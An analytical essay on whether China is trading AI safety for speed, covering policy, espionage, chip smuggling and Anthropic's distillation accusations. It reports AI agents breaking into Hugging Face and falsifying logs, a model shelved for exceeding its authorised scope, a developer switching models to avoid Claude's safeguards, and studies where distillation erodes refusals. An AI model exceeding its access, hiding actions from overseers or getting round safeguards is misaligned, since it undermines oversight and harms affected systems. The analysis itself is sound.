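Officials became more specific in September 2026. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and the authorities published an updated framework for classifying AI risks. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, Samm Sacks (2026) describes another report from that month, linked to the internet regulator, that covers attacks on critical infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over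 superintelligent AI, and recommends evaluating systems before deployment.

Some of this concern is about the Party's own safety. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for a risk control system to be set up swiftly. Samm Sacks quotes an article in which Chen described the danger AI poses to the Party as "cognitive warfare" and warned of fabricated political rumours. A system built to protect the Party could be strict about rumours but do little to check whether a model can attack a power grid.

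The planning agency's statement of 3 November 2026 is better evidence because it came from the body responsible for faster adoption. The State Council had put the agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, in charge of coordinating "AI Plus", and the commission promised safety standards for the whole life of a model. According to Báo Mới, the rules will range from data to computing power, and the commission will review them regularly and change those that no longer fit.

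The agency has a conflict of interest, since strict standards would make its adoption targets harder to meet. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that the agency's planned supervised experiments are meant to allow more trial and error. The transition periods it promised could also delay the rules that matter most. A year's delay for models that can attack networks would show more tolerance of danger than a routine year's delay for a shopping assistant, particularly if officials already had worrying test results.

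Chinese officials may not think they are trading safety for speed. Lu Wei, vice chairman of an industry association that the internet regulator supervises, has argued that a high level of security "safeguards innovation", according to Mint. Officials who believe this could still underestimate a danger, but they would not be knowingly accepting more danger to catch up.

### American orders and the refusal to brake

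The United States, which leads in AI, issues similar orders. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, compares the Five-Year Plan with the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025. Washington's stated aim was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while Beijing wanted to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Both governments want to speed up AI's development and spread, and both favour open-source models despite the safety risks. They differ most over the role of the state. Washington is removing rules it considers obstacles, while Beijing is organising chips, computing power and data.

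| Question | 2017 plan | "AI Plus" (2025) | 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | US AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research or everyday use? | Both | Mainly use | Mainly use, with a push for chips and a brief mention of AGI | Both |
| Dates or quotas? | World leadership by 2030 | Over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | No date for AGI | No adoption quota |
| Money or computing power? | General state support | Promised, without sums | State purchases of computing services; very large clusters | Mainly fewer obstacles for private companies |
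| Does it waive a check? | No; there was no filing procedure yet | It "optimizes" filing, with no details | Some new industries may develop before detailed rules exist | It favours deregulation |

On frontier research and on checks, the American plan looks at least as willing to accept danger as the two recent Chinese ones.

President Trump went further in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that America was ahead of China and should stay ahead. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged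 a need for some regulation without giving specifics, and denied playing down the risks.

In these exchanges, the American government did not order anyone to hurry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Samm Sacks reports that China's Supreme People's Court ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can also be liable for harm to people or property.

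If each company decides for itself, a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted governments involved. But House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that America would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. Here the leading state is refusing precautions because a rival is close, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

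### What is left of the sign

General orders to accelerate are weak evidence of recklessness, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the leader and the main laggard both issue them. An analyst who began with a 20% probability that China was reckless should still be near 20% after reading "AI Plus". The quotas are slightly more informative because Washington has none, but they mostly concern phones, appliances and office software.

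Trump cut the planned period for voluntary model testing from 90 days to 30 after objecting that the order could get in the way of America's lead. If Xi had done the same to avoid losing ground to the United States, many people in Washington would have taken it as proof that China was trading safety for speed. It would have been somewhat better evidence than any quota in "AI Plus", because Xi would have shortened a planned check and given competition with a rival as his reason. But the 90-day period had never taken effect, so the cut would not have shown a government going below a standard it already applied.

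Outsiders would learn more from a change in China's orders to accelerate than from the fact that such orders exist. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives Beijing a new reason to hurry. If Beijing responds by spending more on domestic chips, that is ordinary industrial policy. A deadline for building a frontier model would be more worrying, particularly if the model were also exempt from the coming safety standards. Penalties for cities that miss their adoption quotas would also be more worrying, unless officials were penalized for accidents too.

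Governments do not publish everything they tell companies. Outsiders learned about the pressure on DeepSeek from unnamed people months after it began, and an instruction to skip a safety test would probably be harder to discover. The lack of a public order to compromise safety in frontier AI is therefore only weak evidence that China has not given one.

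## What do espionage, distillation and chip smuggling reveal?

A government can hide an order to skip a safety test, but victims of theft often have reasons to publicise it. In AI, theft takes three main forms: employees carry off trade secrets, developers train their models on a rival's answers without permission (distillation), and dealers smuggle chips past export controls. The cases known by late 2026 strongly suggest that Chinese companies want American AI technology, but they are poor evidence of how much danger those companies, or Beijing, would accept to catch up.

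### Is theft a sign of desperation?

The argument that it is has three steps:

1. A company or state steals technology because it doesn't expect to catch up in time through its own work.
2. Theft is risky. Thieves can go to prison, and companies can face sanctions or lose foreign suppliers. Anyone who accepts these risks must badly want to catch up.
3. Anyone who wants it that badly will accept other risks too, including the risk of releasing an untested model.

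Distilling a rival's model may not show that a company is desperate or careless about safety. Copying appeals even to a company that could manage without it, because it takes a fraction of the time and money of independent development, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The penalties are also light for a company based in China, which may lose only some fake accounts. The risks differ too, since a sanction harms the company that did the copying, while a dangerous model mostly harms other people. A company could therefore willingly break a rival's terms of service and still be careful about what it releases.

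The opposite argument is that a state that can copy has less need to cut corners in its own research. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to tune a model and one month to test it. If training on a stronger model's answers cuts the tuning to four months, the laboratory can test for three months and still launch on the same day. A laboratory that can't copy has less spare time, and testing is one of the few steps it can shorten.

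However, a laboratory need not spend the time it saves by copying on testing. Copying can also add to the danger by making the leader less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, at an enmity of 0.5, a laggard that copies its way from 0.4 behind to 0.2 behind causes the leader to halve its safety level, even if the laggard drops none of its own precautions.

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If theft and carelessness go together, the developers that copy most should test least. If copying is a substitute for cutting corners, developers should test less once they can no longer copy.

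### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. During that time, a Chinese start-up was recruiting him as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

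Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on 20 August that they had not proved this and threw out those seven convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison for stealing the trade secrets.

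Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding.

The best evidence of a link to the state was Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But he applied in late 2023, and the judge had to decide what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors therefore failed to prove the benefit to the state that they had alleged. Even a valid espionage conviction would not have proved that the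 state directed the theft, because a thief can intend to help a government that never asked him to.

The dates also make it less likely that Ding was reacting to the AI gap. He made his first upload about five months before Washington imposed its chip controls in October 2022, and six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He was about to change jobs, which gave him ordinary reasons to take his employer's files.

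### The Super Micro case and the smuggled chips

In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder and director of Super Micro, an American server maker that is one of Nvidia's largest customers. They allege a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. In *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) notes that this would be the largest export-control case in American history. The charges were still allegations when he testified in June.

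Feith also cites a Reuters report that the buyers included two Chinese universities close to the army. If the report is right, restricted chips reached institutions that serve the state, but that doesn't prove Beijing ordered the smuggling, and Feith doesn't allege that it did. Beijing was meanwhile discouraging its companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to have. Feith suggests that Chinese officials may be divided, with some wanting to force laboratories to use Huawei's chips and others holding out for better American ones or already getting them through smuggling and overseas purchases.

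The indictment probably covers only a small part of the trade. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. If each smuggled chip cost an illustrative $40,000, including its share of the server, the alleged scheme would account for about 62,500 chips, less than a tenth of the middle estimate.

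Chip smuggling is a sign of a chip shortage, not of lowered safety standards. Feith, who wants tighter export controls, takes it as a sign that the existing controls are having an effect. That is reasonable, since few people would pay a smuggler for something they could buy legally. A laboratory can use smuggled chips for safety tests as easily as for training, so smuggling might even relieve some of the pressure to cut testing.

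### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. In a June letter to two senators, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

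The longest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It gives totals for five developers, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The totals cover different periods, so the table gives daily averages for comparison.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
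| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. It said that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a resale service for American models through a shell company.

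Only some of these exchanges became training data. Alibaba's operators told Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Anthropic. Zhipu also used Claude to grade and clean data, and Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them.

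Anthropic's September account does not allege that Beijing directed any of this. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the June letter accused the Chinese government of complicity, but nobody has proved this publicly. Some details make close state control unlikely. Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage of one targeted person, uploaded by a user who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. Officials running the operation would probably not have let such material reach an American company, though they could have encouraged copying without knowing how the companies did it.

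### Denials and doubts

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in November. In June the state-run Global Times published a rebuttal by Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that he attributed the claims to anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that companies throughout the industry use distillation. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

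Moonshot's denial conflicts with what a person familiar with the company told Reuters. The person said American defences against distillation had slowed Moonshot down and that it had switched to copying models from Google and Meta, according to The Business Times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a new architecture can improve the main training run while copied answers improve the tuning.

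Anthropic's accusations should also be treated with caution. Only Anthropic has the full records behind its figures, and it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has long supported export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and its June letter is dated the day before a Senate hearing on AI. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which the company defends as fair use. Their complaint doesn't involve fake accounts, but it is a reminder that companies in the leading country also take other people's work without asking.

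In *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished draft, Jernite, Chen and colleagues object that American companies credit distillation for the performance of Chinese models even though the companies' own figures show little access. Their example is DeepSeek, to which Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges in February, against 13 million for MiniMax. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July have since weakened this objection, but they can't explain the performance of DeepSeek's V4 model, which was released in April. The February exchanges might explain some of it, and so might copying that Anthropic missed or that used other companies' models.

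A better test is whether developers slow down when copying becomes harder. Reuters' sources blame stronger defences for part of the recent delays at Zhipu and Moonshot, which suggests that distillation mattered to both. The delays don't show how much of the narrowing of the capability gap came from copying.

### Why counting cases misleads

Suppose thieves steal AI technology 100 times every year. Investigators catch 5% of the thefts at first and 15% after the government gives them more staff. The number of known cases rises from 5 to 15, although the number of thefts hasn't changed. An analyst who didn't know about the extra staff might conclude that the laggard was growing desperate.

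The number of known cases can also fall while theft rises. According to Feith, the Commerce Department was on course in 2026 to add fewer names to its main trade blacklist than in any year of the past decade, even as evidence of smuggling grew. Changes in the law can affect the number of cases too. Feith describes an apparent loophole, created in May 2025, that let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers with Nvidia's best chips. On 31 May 2026 the department stated that such sales need a licence, so a sale that would not have been counted in April could have become a criminal case in June.

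Distillation figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's total grew about twelvefold between February and September, but Anthropic also named more companies, built better detectors and counted over different periods. The figures also overlap, so adding Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter to the 151 million from September would count some exchanges twice.

Cases also come to light years late. Ding began taking files in May 2022, prosecutors charged him 22 months later, and a jury convicted him almost two years after that. A chart of convictions would place his theft in 2026, when China was a few months behind the frontier, rather than in 2022, before ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The FBI called his conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, so the count of such convictions rose from zero to one in January 2026 and fell back to zero in August.

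The most useful figure would be a count of Chinese thefts of AI technology by the date they occurred, starting well before the American chip controls of October 2022. If the controls made China desperate, these thefts should have risen afterwards, and by more than thefts of other technology such as aircraft parts or drugs. Neither Feith nor Anthropic provides such a count. Feith does show that Chinese companies were copying foreign technology long before they had an AI gap to close. In 2011 the American government was already describing China's theft of intellectual property over computer networks as "the largest transfer of wealth in human history". Theft is therefore likely even among developers that are merely competing.

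### Do copied models keep their safeguards?

Distillation could affect safety directly if the copied model learned its teacher's skills but not its refusals. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". Some can't, because they are separate from the model, such as programs that screen requests and systems that ban abusive accounts. Experiments are needed to show whether the copied model also learns its teacher's tendency to refuse.

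Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, ran the experiment closest to what the Chinese companies allegedly did. With access only to a medical model's answers, not its inner workings, they trained a general-purpose model on 25,000 of those answers to harmless medical questions, at a cost of about $12. They then gave both models harmful requests. The general-purpose model gave unsafe answers 46% of the time before this training and 86% after it, so the training weakened safeguards it already had. The medical model was itself poorly protected, giving unsafe answers 66% of the time, so it is an imperfect stand-in for Claude.

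In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that already refused most harmful requests. Each learned from a larger model of the same family, using only harmless instructions. They did this both in a chat format, with markers showing who is speaking, and in plain text. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each model's safeguards weakened most.

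| Model and test | Before | After, chat format | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% |

Other tests showed smaller losses. On SORRY-Bench, for example, Llama's rate of complying with unsafe requests rose only from 27% to 31% in the chat format. Even the worst results left about half of the refusals in place. The damage depended heavily on the format, so a developer that looks for it can limit it. The setting also differs from the Chinese cases, because the student models had access to the probabilities behind each of the teacher's words, which an ordinary customer of Claude can't see.

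Training that involves no copying can also weaken a model's safety. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, its HarmBench rate reached 32%, slightly worse than after distillation. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, which compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason step by step. Models that learned from a stronger reasoning model fell from 80% to 20% on a safety test. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and needs no teacher, also got worse in some respects, with their score for toxic language rising from 18% to 31%. A laboratory that did all its own research would therefore have to check for the same losses.

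Developers can also pass safeguards on deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) trained students on a teacher model that had been adjusted to refuse almost every request, and they picked up its safety behaviour without its excessive refusals. Anthropic's February account suggests that DeepSeek used copying in a similar way to apply China's content rules. DeepSeek's researchers had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach their model to steer away from such topics.

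A copied model's refusals therefore depend largely on what its developer does next. A model built from scratch on harmless answers may never acquire safeguards, and one that already had them may lose some, but further training can add them to either. Dangerous skills may spread more easily than refusals. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model gain biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, though the company published no figures to support this. If it is right, a developer that copies needs to test more than it would for the same gain in ordinary skills, because dangerous abilities can appear in areas it wasn't trying to improve.

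### Copying for skill and accepting danger

The accusation against Zhipu comes closest to evidence of tolerance for danger. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3 Zhipu built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions to them from another American company's model. In Anthropic's account, Zhipu's staff first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because of its safeguards and switched to models whose safeguards they judged weaker. Zhipu wrote in its model card that GLM-5.3's attack skills were growing faster than expected. If Anthropic is right, the company had been training for those skills, although it could still have underestimated how far they would improve.

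Even here, wanting a dangerous skill doesn't necessarily mean accepting the danger, since network defenders want it too. Zhipu also took precautions with GLM-5.3. Moonshot and Alibaba, which top Anthropic's list by total exchanges, took precautions with their own new models that autumn. These measures may have been modest, but they don't fit the prediction that the developers that copy most will take the least care.

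Copying is also so common among China's leading developers that it doesn't distinguish careful ones from careless ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore probably close to 1. Proof that Beijing had ordered the thefts would show how much the state wants to catch up, but very little about which tests it would skip to do so.

The argument that copying spares developers from cutting corners will be easier to test in 2027, as American defences make distillation harder. If the argument is right, Chinese developers should face more pressure to shorten their testing. The November chip rule is also making computing power scarcer, which could have the same effect. The best evidence would come from companies that relied most on copied answers and lost the fewest chips, since a cut in their testing would be hard to attribute to the chip rule.

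## Which rarer signs would be hard to explain as ordinary competition?

Ordinary competitors also copy rivals, rush releases and lobby for lighter rules, so these actions are only weak evidence that a lagging state is trading safety for speed. Actions that make little sense unless someone has decided to accept more danger would be stronger evidence. Five candidates are waiving a safety test for one named model, releasing a model after it has failed a test, hiding incidents, removing safety staff or outside testers soon after the gap widens, and running a secret state programme. Milder versions of all five have appeared outside China, so most of them need a tighter definition before they would be strong evidence.

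### Waiving a test for one model

A regulator might let a flagship model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K4, launch without a check that weaker models still had to pass. Lobbying seldom leads to such an exemption, because it usually loosens a rule for a whole industry. An official who signs a waiver for one model also risks being blamed if that model does harm.

Only officials and the developer's own staff would be sure to see the waiver. Outsiders can look for K4 in the regulator's published list, but its absence wouldn't prove a waiver, because the model might be running under an older filing number. Until the planned standard for AI agents takes effect, China has hardly any written tests for dangerous abilities that it could waive.

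No waiver of this kind is publicly known in China. The nearest American case involved breaking a company rule, not a law. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review major releases. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using OpenAI's technology in the trial, then confirmed that some results had come from an early GPT-4 that the board had not yet reviewed. Microsoft was far behind Google in search at the time, so this looks like a laggard skipping a check, though in a small trial and with no government involved.

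### Releasing a model after a failed test

A release would be hard to explain as ordinary competition if records dated before launch showed that the model had crossed a limit the developer had set in advance, and the developer released it without a repair. A failed test alone is not enough. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a safe model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Careful developers will therefore have records of failures too, along with the repairs and repeat tests that followed.

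Employees would know, and a court or regulator could demand the records. Outsiders mostly depend on leaks or on what developers publish, which may come too late. Moonshot released Kimi K3's technical report along with its parameters, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so a reader who found a worrying result in the report could not have stopped the release.

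In China, the closest case is DeepSeek's easily jailbroken model, though it is not clear that the company had set a limit or measured the weakness before launch. OpenAI has described a milder case of its own from April 2025, when some of its expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was behaving slightly oddly. OpenAI launched the update because other tests and users' reactions looked good, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Since this happened at a company in the leading country, a similar decision in a lagging one would be weak evidence of trading safety for speed. Launching a model despite a failed test for whether it helps with biological weapons would be much harder to explain as ordinary competition.

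### Hiding incidents

A state could abandon a reporting system or order victims to keep quiet. Those most likely to notice are the victims, security companies and foreign governments whose own networks an AI agent has entered.

The Soviet cover-up of an anthrax leak is a historical example. In April 1979 spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, but Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992.

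If a developer hid an incident from its own regulator, or if Beijing punished a company for reporting one, that would be more telling than commercial secrecy, which is far more common. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The company told its staff that April but not the public, because its managers reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. Public silence is also normal in China, where developers report to the authorities.

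Developers may also fail to report an incident because a model hid it from them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Removing safety staff or outside testers

When a laboratory closes its safety team or cuts off outside testers, the timing matters most. Closing the team a month after a rival's surprise launch would look worse than closing it in an ordinary reorganisation. Outsiders can look for evidence of a closure in job advertisements, researchers' public profiles and the names on technical papers. Testers know when they have lost access and can say so unless a contract forbids it.

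A cut to safety staff is harder to explain as cost saving when it is much deeper than cuts elsewhere in the company. A laboratory that loses half its overseas chips and dismisses 20% of all staff, including 20% of its safety staff, is probably saving money, whereas one that dismisses 5% of all staff but 50% of its safety staff has chosen to reduce its safety work. A developer may also have a good reason to pause outside tests, such as a test environment that lets models reach the internet.

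The best-known cut to safety work again comes from the leader. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control much more capable future systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its heads resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI was not trailing anyone by much, so lagging can't explain the decision. No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have made such a cut after the American chip rule of November 2026, and ByteDance began enlarging its safety staff a month before the rule.

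Developers of open-weight models can't shut evaluators out for long, because anyone can download the weights and test them. If Chinese companies keep more of their weights private, as Alibaba has begun to do, foreign testers will lose that access even if no one meant to exclude them.

### Running a secret state programme

A rarer sign would be a secret state programme to train frontier models, with a deadline for catching up and no independent safety review. Exempting military work from civilian rules, by contrast, is ordinary. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and China's generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public.

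The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, came close to this. The United States began it fearing that Germany was ahead. Its physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. But the army neither warned nor evacuated the people living near the first test in July 1945. So a secret programme may take great care over one danger and neglect another.

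Secret programmes are hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. For AI, analysts could look for well-known researchers who stop publishing, chips that no company admits to using, and large new data centres with no customers. These clues could reveal a programme, but analysts would learn little from them about its safety tests.

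Neither China nor the United States is publicly known to have a secret programme to train frontier models. In November 2024 an official commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Chinese officials could have taken that as a sign of American recklessness, as Americans would have if a Chinese body had proposed it.

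Agreements on military AI don't yet make this work more visible. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

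### Russia's early approval of Sputnik V

Russia publicly skipped a major test of a vaccine, and later data showed how the vaccine performed. On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. The Gamaleya Institute, a state research centre, had given it to 76 volunteers with no placebo group and had not published any results.

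Russia was behind at that point, as Moderna and Pfizer had each begun a trial with about 30,000 people two weeks earlier. A trial of that size shows whether a vaccine prevents disease and can reveal rarer side effects. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is only about a 7% chance that any of 76 volunteers will be harmed. Russia approved its vaccine before its own large trial began in September.

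Outsiders could see nearly all of this. Public registers listed the size of the early trials, and Russia's Association of Clinical Trials Organizations urged the health ministry to wait. A public government decree of April 2020 had allowed faster, conditional registration of medicines for emergencies. So Russia had openly lowered its normal standard, rather than secretly waiving a test for one product, and then claimed a victory over its rivals.

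The rollout was more careful than the announcement. Mass vaccination began in December 2020, when the large trial was still under way but had produced its first results. Other countries had also moved early. China approved a vaccine for its armed forces in June 2020, before any large trial had finished. Delay meant more deaths during the pandemic, which gave governments a reason to hurry that doesn't exist in a race between chatbots.

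The Gamaleya researchers published interim results for Sputnik V in The Lancet in February 2021. In the trial, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people (0.11%) had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 (1.26%) who had received a placebo, a reduction of about 92%. The biologist Enrico Bucci and others pointed out inconsistencies in the reported numbers and complained that they couldn't get the underlying data. The European Medicines Agency began a review but never approved the vaccine. Hungary used it alongside four others, and researchers there found it about 86% effective against infection and 97.5% effective against death from Covid-19.

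A reckless procedure can yield a sound product. Suppose 80% of vaccines that look promising in small trials turn out to work. A government that always skips the large trial will approve a working vaccine four times out of five. In those cases, anyone who judges the government by results will call it prudent, although it took a one-in-five risk of giving people a vaccine that didn't work.

An analyst should judge a developer's decision to release an AI model by what the developer knew at the time. If Zhipu released its next flagship untested and nothing went wrong in 2027, that would not show that the release had been safe. Likewise, misuse of a model that had been tested for months would not show that its developer had been reckless.

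### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer determined to win whatever the risks would be unlikely to give up a launch for that reason.

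Other motives could have contributed to the decision to shelve the launch. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The company also had GPT-6 Astra on sale already, which made waiting easier for it than for a laggard without a competitive model. Staff can also go on using a model internally after its launch is shelved.

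A Chinese lab delaying a model over safety would be strong evidence against recklessness, but such a delay would be hard to recognise in 2027. If Moonshot postponed K4 and blamed a bad safety test, but had also lost its rented chips, it might be citing safety to make an unavoidable delay look better. The claim would be more convincing if the model had finished training, a named outside tester confirmed the problem, and Moonshot published the repaired model's results.

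### Conduct that is easy to display or hide

Publishing a safety policy is nearly as easy as making an official promise. The policy is informative only if it commits the developer to something demanding that outsiders can check, such as giving a named tester a month with each finished model.

Developers can also manipulate any indicator they know analysts are watching. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI developer could even more easily manipulate the wait between a model's launch and the release of its parameters. If foreign analysts praised Zhipu for waiting two weeks, it could keep waiting two weeks without running any tests.

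Analysts can check things that are hard to fake, such as how a downloaded model performs on questions its developer hasn't seen, or whether a promised safety department has produced any findings that delayed a product. These checks don't work for military systems, because outsiders can't get the model or the documents.

### What the incident channel could reveal

China and the United States agreed at the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House announced both in a fact sheet on 25 September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

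Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A hotline is poorly suited to discussing deliberate attacks if the government receiving the call suspects the one making it.

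According to Triolo, both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind. With both systems in place, analysts could compare what each government reported with what the other had found independently. Suppose American companies traced ten break-ins in a year to Chinese AI agents. If Beijing had already reported eight of them, its reporting would be working fairly well. If it had reported only one, it would be either hiding the others or unaware of them, and a strict domestic reporting requirement would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

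The dialogue could also help distinguish recklessness from lack of skill. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that officials can't take the other side's assurances on trust but can often tell whether it has thought seriously about a risk and how to test for it. If Chinese officials explained in detail how to test whether a model can evade human control, and Chinese laboratories then released models without that test, lack of knowledge would no longer be a good explanation for skipping it. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

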